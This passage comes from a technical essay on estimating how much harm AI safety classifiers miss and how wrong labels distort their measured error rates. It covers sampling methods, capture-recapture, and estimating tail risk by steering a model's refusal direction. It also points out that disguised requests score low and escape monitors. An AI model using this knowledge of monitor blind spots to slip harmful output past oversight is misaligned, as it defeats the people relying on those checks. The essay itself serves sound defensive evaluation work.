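Lawyers have a similar problem in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, often with the help of a classifier. To check for missed documents, reviewers read a random sample of what the search left behind. The share of everything left behind that is relevant is called elusion. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and that this led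 to an "odd fixation" in the field on that number.

The test can work well when relevant documents are common. If a search finds 90,000 relevant documents and leaves 800,000 unread, a sample of 2,399 unread documents with no relevant ones limits the misses to about 1,000, so recall is at least 98.9%. In the ten-million-exchange example, a sample of the same size with no harmful exchanges would still allow about 12,500 misses, and would show only that recall is at least 4%. A margin of two percentage points would be useless there, since 2% of the unflagged traffic is 200,000 exchanges.

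When harm is rare, even a useless classifier can have low elusion (the share of unflagged traffic that is harmful), just as it can have high accuracy. If 625 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that flags nothing has an elusion of 0.006%. A low elusion therefore mostly reflects low prevalence. Elusion becomes informative only when developers convert it into a number of misses and compare that with the number of detections.

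According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall. The paper also criticizes validating only the classifier when a keyword search has already discarded part of the collection, because recall has to count every relevant document in the original collection. The same problem affects safety classifiers that run in stages, because recall measured only on traffic the first classifier escalated leaves out any harm it missed.

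### Sampling by score band

A random sample spends almost all its labels on exchanges that nobody would suspect. The classifier's scores offer a better way to choose, since an exchange just below the threshold is more likely to be harmful than one near zero. The usual design is stratified sampling:

1. Record the score of every unflagged exchange.
2. Divide the scores into bands before reading anything. Let band $h$ contain $N_h$ exchanges.
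3. Draw $n_h$ exchanges at random from each band, with more from the suspicious bands than their size alone would justify.
4. Label them and let $x_h$ be the number of harmful ones, so that $\hat p_h = x_h/n_h$.
5. Multiply each band's harmful share by its size and add up the results.

The estimated number of misses and its variance are

$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h \hat p_h, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat M) = \sum_h N_h^2\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h-1}.$$

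With $T$ confirmed detections, the estimated recall is $T/(T+\hat M)$, and its standard error is approximately $T\sigma_M/(T+\hat M)^2$, where $\sigma_M$ is the standard error of $\hat M$.

If the team in the example uses all 3,000 labels on the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges and finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 100 misses in that band. For a random sample of the same size from all unflagged traffic, the bound was 10,000. With at most about 100 misses in the band, recall is at least 500/600, or 83%, among harmful exchanges that score in the band or above the threshold.

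The number of misses among the other 9,895,000 exchanges remains unbounded. If one in 100,000 of these exchanges is harmful, they contain about 99 more misses, and recall could be as low as 72%. If one in 10,000 is harmful, recall could be as low as 31%. A request in code, or one whose purpose is clear only from an earlier conversation, may well score near zero, so reading exchanges near the threshold won't reveal it.

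Spreading the labels over all bands doesn't solve this. Suppose the team reads 1,000 exchanges in each of three bands:

| Unflagged exchanges | Number in band | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 60 |
| Next highest | 90,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 90 |
| The rest | 9,895,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give 150 misses and a recall of 77%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. But the lowest band adds nothing to the variance only because its sample contained no harm. One harmful exchange in that sample would have added 9,895 misses and reduced the estimated recall to 5%. An accurate report would therefore give the recall as 77% if the lowest band contains no harm, and add that 1,000 clean labels can't exclude 30,000 misses in that band.

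Variance is smallest when each band gets labels in proportion to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Even if only one exchange in a million in the lowest band were harmful, this rule would assign that band almost three quarters of the 3,000 labels, because the band is so large. The team would almost certainly find no harmful exchanges among those roughly 2,200. With 3,000 labels, a team therefore does better to bound the harm in the upper bands well and state its assumption about the rest.

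The team can check that assumption with little effort by seeing where red-team attacks that evade the classifier fall among the scores of real traffic. If most of them land in the top 100,000, the bound on that band covers most attacks of that kind, but if half score lower, the bound leaves out a large part of the harm.

Stratification works best when the classifier ranks almost all positive cases near the top. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) evaluates a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes on its meetings with companies. Most paragraphs about wages scored above 0.9, and paragraphs scoring below 0.6 were very rarely about wages. Over 1,000 repeated draws, sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the estimated recall to 0.014, from 0.034 with random sampling. The average estimate was almost the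 same under both methods and close to the true recall of 95%.

Estimates are less precise when positives are scarce and the classifier's scores are poor. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built language-model classifiers to find flaws in records of AI agents taking tests. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, then weighted each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. They estimated that a usable measurement of recall needs about 100 verified positives, but struggled to find that many. One classifier's estimated recall for records in which a tool had failed was 74% (95% interval 42% to 100%). These flaws were far more common than one in 100,000.

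### Unequal sampling probabilities

Score bands treat every exchange in a band alike. Importance sampling instead gives each exchange its own known probability of selection, then corrects for the uneven selection. If each draw picks exchange $j$ with probability $p_j$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the $i$-th drawn exchange is harmful and 0 otherwise, then $m$ draws with replacement give

$$\hat M = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i}{p_i}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat M)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{y_i}{p_i}-\hat M\right)^2.$$

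In a uniform sample of 3,000 from the example, each harmful exchange found represents about 3,300 misses. If selection probabilities vary, an exchange with ten times the average probability represents about 330 misses, and one with a tenth of the average represents about 33,000. Adding these numbers for all the harmful exchanges found gives an unbiased estimate of total misses, as long as every harmful exchange has some chance of selection.

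Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has used this method daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates how many views go to content that breaks the site's rules, but the same calculation estimates misses if a team applies it to unflagged traffic. Leaving out the number of views, the selection weight of an item with risk score $s_j$ is

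$$w_j = s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the sample favors high-scoring items. In three policy areas, favoring these items increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

Sampling that favors high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues where 0.5% of items broke the rules, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but cut the effective sample size to 8% of the number of labels. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominated the estimate. When the simulated scores were less accurate, the estimate stayed nearly unbiased, but its interval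 widened by up to 63%.

Marchant and Rubinstein derive the probabilities that minimize the variance. For recall, their general formula gives

$$p_j \propto \sqrt{\pi_j}\times\begin{cases}\varepsilon & \text{if exchange } j \text{ is unflagged}\\ 1-\varepsilon & \text{if it is flagged,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the chance that the exchange is harmful. An unflagged exchange with a 1% chance of being harmful should therefore be ten times as likely to enter the sample as one with a 0.01% chance. Nobody knows these chances in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein start from the classifier's scores and update the estimates after each batch of labels.

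They tested this on seven datasets, the most unbalanced of which had 3,381 negatives for every positive. The main comparison used the F1 score. On one dataset with about 1,000 negatives per positive, random sampling and stratified sampling in proportion to band size had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favored informative cases. With 5,000 labels, random sampling produced precision-recall curves so variable that the paper calls them "essentially useless", while importance sampling stayed close to the true curve. The advantage mostly disappeared on less unbalanced datasets.

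These gains apply to the average error of the estimate, but the worst-case bound on misses when the sample contains no harm can get worse. If a team makes half its 3,000 draws uniformly and half by score, an exchange with a score near zero has only half the selection chance it would have in a plain random sample. In the worst case, all the misses have such scores, and a sample with no harm could leave about 20,000 of them undetected instead of 10,000. A team should therefore report the worst-case bound alongside the estimate.

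### Active testing

Active testing uses the labels collected so far to choose the next case to label, aiming to reduce the variance of the estimate as much as possible. *Active Testing* (2021) shows that it is best to sample cases in proportion to their loss, the numerical penalty for the model's error on each case. If the tester knew every loss, a single draw would be enough to recover the average exactly. In practice the tester has to predict the losses, usually with a second model called a surrogate. For missed harm, the loss is 1 for a harmful unflagged exchange and 0 for a harmless one, so the surrogate has to predict which unflagged exchanges are harmful.

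A plain average of the sampled losses would be too high, because the method seeks out errors. The standard correction is the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). For $M_L$ labels from a pool of $N$ cases, without repeats, it is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M_L}\sum_{m=1}^{M_L} v_m \ell_m, \qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-M_L}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th case chosen and $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester chose it from the cases still unlabelled. If all choices are uniform, every $v_m$ equals 1 and the formula becomes an ordinary average. Multiplying $\hat R$ by the number of unflagged exchanges gives the estimated number of misses.

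*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that uniform sampling is also unbiased, so LURE improves on it only if the selection rule reduces the variance. Rules from active learning, which chooses cases to train on, don't necessarily reduce it. They favor cases that would teach the model something new and avoid inherently ambiguous ones. A tester needs to sample the ambiguous cases too, because the classifier's errors on them count as much as any others. In an image-classification experiment, *Active Testing* found that a common active learning rule did worse than favoring cases where the model was uncertain.

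*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also uses cheap predictions to reduce the variance. In its simplest form, with a prediction $g_j$ of whether each unflagged exchange is harmful, the idea is

$$\hat M = \sum_j g_j + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i-g_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term adds up the predictions for all unflagged traffic, and the second uses the labelled sample to correct their errors. When the predictions are accurate, the corrections and the variance are small. Poor predictions widen the confidence interval but don't bias the estimate. The paper derives confidence intervals that are valid for large samples, but a sample with only one or two harmful exchanges doesn't count as large, even if it contains many harmless ones.

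The surrogate's independence from the classifier matters more here than its average accuracy. If the surrogate is the classifier itself, or a model with the same training data, it will assign low probabilities to the harmful exchanges that the classifier misses. The sample will then rarely include them, so the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally huge when one is sampled. A better choice is a different model that reads the whole conversation or has information about the user's account.

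### A second detector and capture-recapture

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later make a second. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) compares its own method with a version of capture-recapture for two inspectors who check the same goods, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions uses in counting software faults and relevant academic articles.

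For a safety classifier, the second catch comes from another detector running on the same traffic. If the first finds $n_1$ harmful exchanges, the second finds $n_2$, and both find $n_{12}$ of the same ones, then

$$\hat N_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{n_1n_2}{n_{12}}, \qquad \text{estimated recall of the first} = \frac{n_{12}}{n_2}.$$

Suppose the second detector finds 200 harmful exchanges in the example, and the classifier has flagged 164 of them. The estimated recall is then 82%, with a standard error of about three percentage points, and the estimated total is 610 harmful exchanges. The team only had to read what the second detector flagged, so the method looks very efficient.

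It depends on the two detectors being independent. The same counts could arise from traffic with 1,000 harmful exchanges, half of them openly worded and half disguised:

| | Number | Classifier finds | Second detector finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly worded | 500 | 450 | 180 | 162 |
| Disguised | 500 | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 164 |

The true recall is 50%. Within each row the detectors are independent, but both find openly worded requests much more easily, so the second detector mostly finds harm that the classifier was likely to catch anyway. The three-point standard error does not account for this.

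The results from Mohl and colleagues allow a rough check on real data, because they report the recall of two scanners separately and combined. From these figures one can work out how many flaws both scanners found, then compare the capture-recapture estimate with the recall measured against human labels:

| Type of flaw | Recall of the GPT-5.4 scanner, from human labels | Recall by capture-recapture |
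|---|---|---|
| Answers left where the agent can find them | 70% | 88% |
| Answers that are easy to guess | 93% | 100% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 76% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 20% |

The largest error is in the direction expected if the same flaws were easy for both scanners to detect. But the measured recalls have wide intervals, so the smaller differences mean little.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject capture-recapture for a related problem, counting posts that a platform wrongly removed. They do so because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to provoke an appeal and to look wrong to an auditor. They call the resulting estimate "unstable to the point of uselessness".

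In capture-recapture, only a random second sample is independent of the first by design. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) combines routine disease surveillance with a random sample. In a simulation with about 1,000 cases and a prevalence of 10%, 300 random tests alone estimated the number of cases with a standard deviation of 278, and adding the surveillance data reduced it to 239. This gain is useful for a common disease, but a random sample of 3,000 exchanges will probably contain no harmful ones, so none could be matched to those found by the first sample.

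Other estimators relax the assumption that every case is equally easy to find. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies one of them to document review, to estimate how many relevant documents the reviewers have yet to find. Its cautious version uses the 95% confidence interval instead of the point estimate to decide when to stop the review, and performed well in simulations. These methods cannot count harm that every detector is almost certain to miss.

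### Confirmed misses put a ceiling on recall

The second detector is still useful without the independence assumption. It found 36 harmful exchanges that the classifier had missed, so the classifier's recall can't be higher than 500/536, or 93%. Agarwal and colleagues develop this argument for content moderation. With $T$ correct detections and $C$ confirmed misses,

$$\text{recall} \le \frac{T}{T+C}.$$

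The ceiling on recall is valid however the misses were found. If people report only the most obvious misses, $C$ is smaller and the ceiling is higher than it could be. A random sample that contains no harm sets a floor on recall. In the example, the 3,000 random labels and the second detector together show only that recall is between 5% and 93%.

For the ceiling to hold, $T$ has to include every correct detection in the same traffic and period, even if another part of the system made it. If $T$ is an estimate, the calculation needs its upper bound. Some of the reviewers' corrections will be mistaken, so Agarwal and colleagues replace $C$ with $(1-\delta)C$, where $\delta$ is an upper limit on the share of mistaken ones. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test how tight the ceiling is in practice. For weapons-related requests, user reports will probably add little, because people who obtain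 dangerous help have no reason to report it. Most confirmed misses would have to come from other detectors or from investigations of particular accounts.

### Rare harmful outputs from a single prompt

Traffic shows only the answers a model happened to give. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when five small open models are given the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, 1.6% of the prompts produced a harmful answer. When it sampled 10,000 answers per prompt, 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer.

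Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by partly removing the pattern in its internal activations associated with refusal, a technique called activation steering. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less, or more, likely the original model was to write it:

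$$\hat P(\text{harmful}\mid c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is one of $k$ sampled answers, $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities under the original and unsafe models, and $h$ is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful. For example, suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model does so 10% of the time. In 500 samples, the unsafe model would produce about 50 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. The original model would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers in 500 samples.

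If the unsafe model differs too much from the original, a few answers receive very large weights. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing the two models' probabilities and by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They use 10% of the prompts to choose these settings and the steering strength that together bring sampling closest to the ideal distribution. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the paper reports that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

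The evidence is weaker for the rarest outputs. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples, so a reference value of one in 10,000 rests on a single harmful answer, and its 95% interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out prompts with no harmful answer in their 10,000 samples. Some of the paper's estimates are far below one in 10,000, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$, which ordinary sampling could not realistically check.

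Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 prompts, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one prompt about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request.

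To predict the risk from new prompts, they use the distribution of the estimates. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Predictions from 30% of the reworded prompts agreed well with results on the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have appeared in both parts, which makes the test weaker evidence about new requests.

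The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model, and its estimates depend on a fallible judge. A developer could adapt it to missed harm by setting $h$ to 1 only when an answer is harmful and the safety classifier fails to flag it. The method would then estimate the probability of a miss for each prompt. To estimate the number of misses in deployment, the developer would still need a representative sample of the prompts that real users send, including the rare ones that lead to harm.

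## When the harm labels are wrong

All the estimates so far assume that the labels are correct. In real test sets, some harmful cases are labelled harmless and some harmless cases are labelled harmful, because a rater made a mistake, a language model labelled them badly or the policy was unclear. One wrong label in 1,000 hardly matters in most machine learning, but it can make the measured rejection ten times too low for a classifier with a rejection of 10,000.

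### Harmful cases in the harmless set

Let $\rho$ be the share of the harmless set that is truly harmful, $f$ the true false positive rate, and $\varepsilon$ the share of the hidden harmful cases that the classifier flags. A tester who trusts the labels counts every flag as a false alarm, so the measured rate is

$$f_{\text{meas}} = (1-\rho)f + \rho\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a team has a million exchanges labelled harmless, but 1,000 of them are actually harmful. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless ones, it flags about 900 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones. The team counts all 1,000 flags as false alarms and reports a false positive rate of one in 1,000, when the true rate is one in 10,000.

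More data doesn't help. The statistical error on 1,000 false alarms is about 3%, so the 95% interval for the rejection runs from about 940 to 1,070. Ten times as many exchanges would narrow it to between 980 and 1,020, still nowhere near 10,000. However good the classifier is, the measured rejection can't rise much above $1/(\rho\varepsilon)$, which is about 1,100 in this example. The table gives the measured rejection at 90% efficiency:

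| True rejection | 1 in 100,000 harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 920 | 530 |
| 10,000 | 9,200 | 5,300 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 53,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 |

In the last column, one classifier's true rejection is ten times another's, but its measured rejection is only 10% higher. A worse classifier can even score higher than a better one. If a classifier with a true false positive rate of one in 10,000 caught half the hidden harmful cases instead of 90%, its measured rejection would rise from 1,000 to about 1,700.

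A random sample of traffic contains harmful examples at their natural prevalence. If that is one in 100,000, labeling them all harmless causes little error in the measured rejection (the number of harmless examples per false positive) until the true rejection approaches 100,000. Test sets of difficult harmless cases are more at risk, because questions about toxicology or explosives are more likely to include harmful ones, and raters are more likely to mislabel them.

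If a team knows roughly how much harm the set contains, it can subtract it:

$$f = \frac{f_{\text{meas}}-\rho\varepsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

Physicists do this when they measure rejection in real collisions, where nobody knows which particle started each jet. In *Performance of top-quark and W-boson tagging with ATLAS in Run 2*, the team used simulation to predict how many real W bosons, Z bosons and top quarks the background samples contained. They subtracted these and calculated the rejection from what remained. They allowed for a 25% error in the prediction, which made a negligible difference because the samples were so pure.

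Subtraction works only when the contamination is small compared with the false alarms. In the example of a million exchanges, a 25% error in the count of 900 harmful flags is 225 flags, more than twice the 100 false alarms the team wants to count. If only ten of the million exchanges were harmful, the team would subtract nine flags from 109, and the same 25% error would be about two flags, which would barely matter.

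A safety team has an easier option, because people can reread a conversation. If the team rereads all 1,000 flagged exchanges and removes the 900 harmful ones, 100 false alarms remain among 999,100 cases, which gives a rejection of about 10,000. The 100 harmful exchanges the classifier missed are still in the set, but they hardly change the total.

### Harmless cases in the harmful set

Let $\eta$ be the share of the harmful set that is really harmless, and $f_h$ the share of those mislabelled cases that the classifier flags. The measured efficiency is

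$$\varepsilon_{\text{meas}} = (1-\eta)\varepsilon + \eta f_h.$$

With a fixed threshold, labelling errors usually make the classifier look worse than it is. If 10% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless and the classifier correctly ignores all of them, a true efficiency of 95% appears as 85.5%.

The damage is greater when the harmful examples determine the threshold. Take 100 examples labelled harmful, ten of them really harmless, and a requirement to catch 95%. The classifier must flag 95 examples, but only 90 are harmful, so even a perfect ranking forces the threshold down until five of the ten harmless ones are flagged too. In general, if the required efficiency $X$ is above $1-\eta$, then

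$$f_h \ge \frac{X-(1-\eta)}{\eta},$$

which gives one half in this case. The ten mislabelled cases are probably more alarming than ordinary traffic, since someone took them for harmful. The classifier therefore won't flag half of all traffic, but its rejection on borderline requests like these will be about 2.

Wrong labels also shift the threshold at lower targets. To flag 80 of the 100 examples without flagging any of the 10 harmless ones, the classifier must catch 80 of the 90 harmful ones, a true efficiency of 89%. If each extra percentage point of efficiency reduces the rejection by about 10%, as in the earlier example, the nine extra points reduce it from 2,500 to about 1,000.

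### Slips, shared mistakes and disputes

The effect of a wrong label depends on how it came about. A slip is an accident, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and has nothing to do with the classifier's score. If all the errors are slips, the mislabelled cases behave like other cases of their true kind, so $f_h=f$ and the two formulas combine to give

$$\varepsilon_{\text{meas}}-f_{\text{meas}} = (1-\eta-\rho)(\varepsilon-f).$$

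Random labeling errors make a classifier look worse at separating harmful from harmless cases. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that read text and images, makes a similar argument about a gap between two performance measures. Swapping a random share $s$ of the labels multiplies the gap by $1-2s$ on average, so random errors can't have created it. The paper adds that errors related to the score could enlarge the gap, and that its human check covered only 20 items.

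If the labels come from a model that resembles the classifier, the two can make the same mistakes, which can make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose traffic contains 1,000 harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 800. An LLM labels the traffic and recognizes 90% of the harm that the classifier caught but only 40% of the harm it missed. The LLM therefore labels 720 + 80 = 800 of these exchanges harmful. The classifier flagged 720 of those, so it appears to catch 90% of the harm instead of 80%. If the LLM had missed the same number of harmful exchanges at random, the estimate would have stayed at 80%. Also, when both models mistake a harmless exchange for a harmful one, a false alarm counts as a correct detection.

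Using a model to clean the labels can put the same mistakes in both the training and test data. *Protect* (2025), which describes a set of safety classifiers for businesses, used a larger "teacher" model to relabel existing safety data. The teacher's labels differed from about 20% of the original labels, and the developers checked samples of the changes by hand. If a team trains and tests a classifier on labels from the same teacher, the test can't reveal mistakes that the classifier learned from the teacher.

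A dispute is a case where careful people disagree because they interpret the policy differently. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had annotators relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The annotators agreed with the original label on 72.5% of prompts, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common for adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, than for other prompts (18.7% against 7.0%). Neither set of labels is clearly correct, so no single error rate describes this disagreement.

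A team can tell these problems apart by relabelling a sample. A rater who sees the same case again will usually correct a slip, but a dispute will remain when another rater checks the case against the written policy. To find shared mistakes, the team needs labels from people who haven't seen either model's output.

The simplest way to handle disputed cases is to report the result twice, counting them first as harmless and then as harmful. In the earlier example of 40 apparent false alarms in 100,000 cases, suppose rereading shows that 25 are harmless, ten are harmful and five are disputed. The rejection rises from 2,500 to about 3,300 if the disputed cases are counted as harmless, or to 4,000 if they are counted as harmful.

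### Rereading the errors

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, shows how much rereading apparent errors can change a result. It describes two open classifiers that screen users' prompts. The developers checked 1,420 apparent errors from two rounds of testing on English benchmarks against their own written policy. They judged that the label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), that the classifier was wrong in 648 (45.6%) and that 41 (2.9%) were ambiguous.

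The two types of error were very different. The developers blamed the label for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Their explanation is that benchmark raters label borderline prompts harmful to be safe. They then recalculated the error rates:

| | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, corrected | False positive rate, original | False positive rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
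| Smaller model (0.8B) | 9.5% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Larger model (4B) | 9.6% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The developers' relabeling is good evidence that the benchmarks don't match HaloGuard's policy, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks' labels are wrong. The prompts they moved from harmful to safe include requests for a joke about men, 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" and a plan for world domination. A benchmark with a rule against demeaning humor could reasonably label the joke request harmful. The developers were also judging their own system, and every label they overturned made it look better.

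The HaloGuard paper calls the corrected rates conservative because ambiguous and unreviewed errors still count as failures. In one of the two rounds, the review covered 63% of the false alarms and 74% of the misses, but it left out all the cases where the classifier and the benchmark agreed. If raters often label harmless prompts harmful, HaloGuard has probably flagged some of those prompts too, and those false alarms count as correct detections.

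This omission could matter a lot. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, the smaller model's original error rates would give 95 misses and 43 false positives. If rereading the misses moved 73 of them to the harmless side, the false positive rate would fall from 4.3% to 43/1,073, or 4.0%. If 45 of the 905 detections were also harmless, the rate would be 88/1,118, or 7.9%.

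The corrected false positive rates are also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The developers attribute the drop in these rates almost entirely to the larger number of harmless cases after relabelling. If the published rates pool all cases, the number of harmless cases would have to grow by about a third, which would require roughly five prompts labelled harmful for every harmless one. Judging by the numbers of errors the developers reviewed, the mix appears to be much more even. The discrepancy could arise if the published rates are averages of the rates on separate benchmarks.

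After a review of some of the GLiGuard safety classifier's errors on five benchmarks, *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or wrong labels and concludes that the true false positive rate is lower than the measured one. HaloGuard's developers, by contrast, judged 97% of the false alarms they reviewed to be the classifier's mistakes. Both could be right, because the benchmarks and policies differ. For the same reason, a team can't assume that the label error rate from another team's audit applies to its own data.

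Rereading only the errors would make the classifier look better even if every label were correct. If a careless reviewer overturned 20% of labels at random, 20 out of 100 real false alarms would be relabeled as harmful. Only 80 would still count as false alarms, so the rejection would rise by a quarter. To avoid this bias, the team should mix the errors with a random sample of cases on which the label and the classifier agree. Reviewers shouldn't see the old label or the classifier's decision, and ideally they shouldn't have built the classifier. The team then weights each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the earlier estimates of missed harm.

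### An audit of inherited labels

Many test sets take their labels from older collections, including any mistakes. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited the test set for their own detector of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to a model in text it reads. The set's 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign records took their labels from the original collections or templates, and nobody checked those labels independently.

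Eight records were drawn at random from 143 false alarms that the full detector raised and a simpler set of rules did not. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which was labelled benign but which the detector was right to flag. Another was a request for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels weren't designed to cover.

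Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş caution that this sample can't provide an error rate. One wrong label in eight gives a 95% interval from 0.3% to 53%. But even one harmful record among those labeled benign limits what the set can measure, because a perfect detector would flag it and its measured rejection could be no higher than 1,521. This limit hardly matters for the detector in the audit, which flagged 11.7% of the benign records, but it would make a classifier with a rejection of 10,000 look much worse than it is.

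The way the set grew could also have multiplied the errors. About two thirds of its records consist of a text placed inside one of five fixed templates, and nearly all of those texts also appear on their own elsewhere in the set. Each copy has the same label as its original, so one wrong label can become several, and agreement among copies is not evidence that the label is right. The largest group of related records has eleven members.

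The templates also reveal the label. Four of them contain attack phrases and appear only with malicious text, while the neutral one appears only with benign text. A rule that uses only the template catches 72.8% of malicious records with no false positives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that putting 747 benign texts in the neutral template cut the detector's false positive rate on them from 21.2% to 3.2%.

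What counts as a flag also needed a clear definition, because the detector can allow a request, block it or refer it to a person. Its false positive rate on the whole set is 11.7% if a referral counts as a flag and 1.5% if only a block does. The second figure leaves out most of the work the detector creates, since it referred 68.5% of all records to a person.

### Several raters and agreement models

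Having several people label each case and using the majority label reduces random mistakes. If three raters each independently mislabel 5% of cases, the majority label is wrong on about 0.7%. But if all three misread the same clause of the policy, the majority label will contain the same mistake.

Simple agreement is a poor check when harm is rare. Two raters who each mark a random 1% of cases as harmful will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

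$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for these two raters. It measures only consistency, so raters who share a misunderstanding can still score close to 1.

The Dawid-Skene model (1979) estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each rater labels harmful and harmless cases correctly. It then recalculates the probability that each case is harmful, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

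The model can overrule a majority. Suppose each of three raters recognizes 95% of harmful cases and 99% of harmless ones, and one case in 1,000 is harmful. If two raters call a case harmful and the third disagrees, the votes multiply the odds of harm by

$$\frac{0.95^2\times0.05}{0.01^2\times0.99}\approx 456.$$

If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, these votes give only a 31% probability that the exchange they label is harmful. If one in ten were harmful, as might be the case among flagged exchanges, the same votes would give 98%.

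The standard model assumes that raters make independent errors given the true label. Difficult cases violate this assumption because they tend to confuse all the raters, and the model then treats a shared mistake as strong evidence for the wrong label. The model also needs enough harmful cases to estimate how often each rater recognizes them. A team with 20 harmful examples is better off having the raters discuss each disputed one and record which part of the policy decided it.

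### Correcting for a judge's error rate

If a team has more cases than people can read, it can use a language model, called an LLM judge, to label them. If the team knows how often the judge labels harmless cases as harmful and harmful cases as harmless, it can correct its count of harmful cases without finding out which labels are wrong.

Let $q_1$ be the share of harmful cases that the judge labels harmful (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of harmless cases that it labels harmless (its specificity). If the true share of harmful cases is $\theta$, the judge will label a share

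$$p = q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

harmful. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{J}, \qquad J = \hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0).$$

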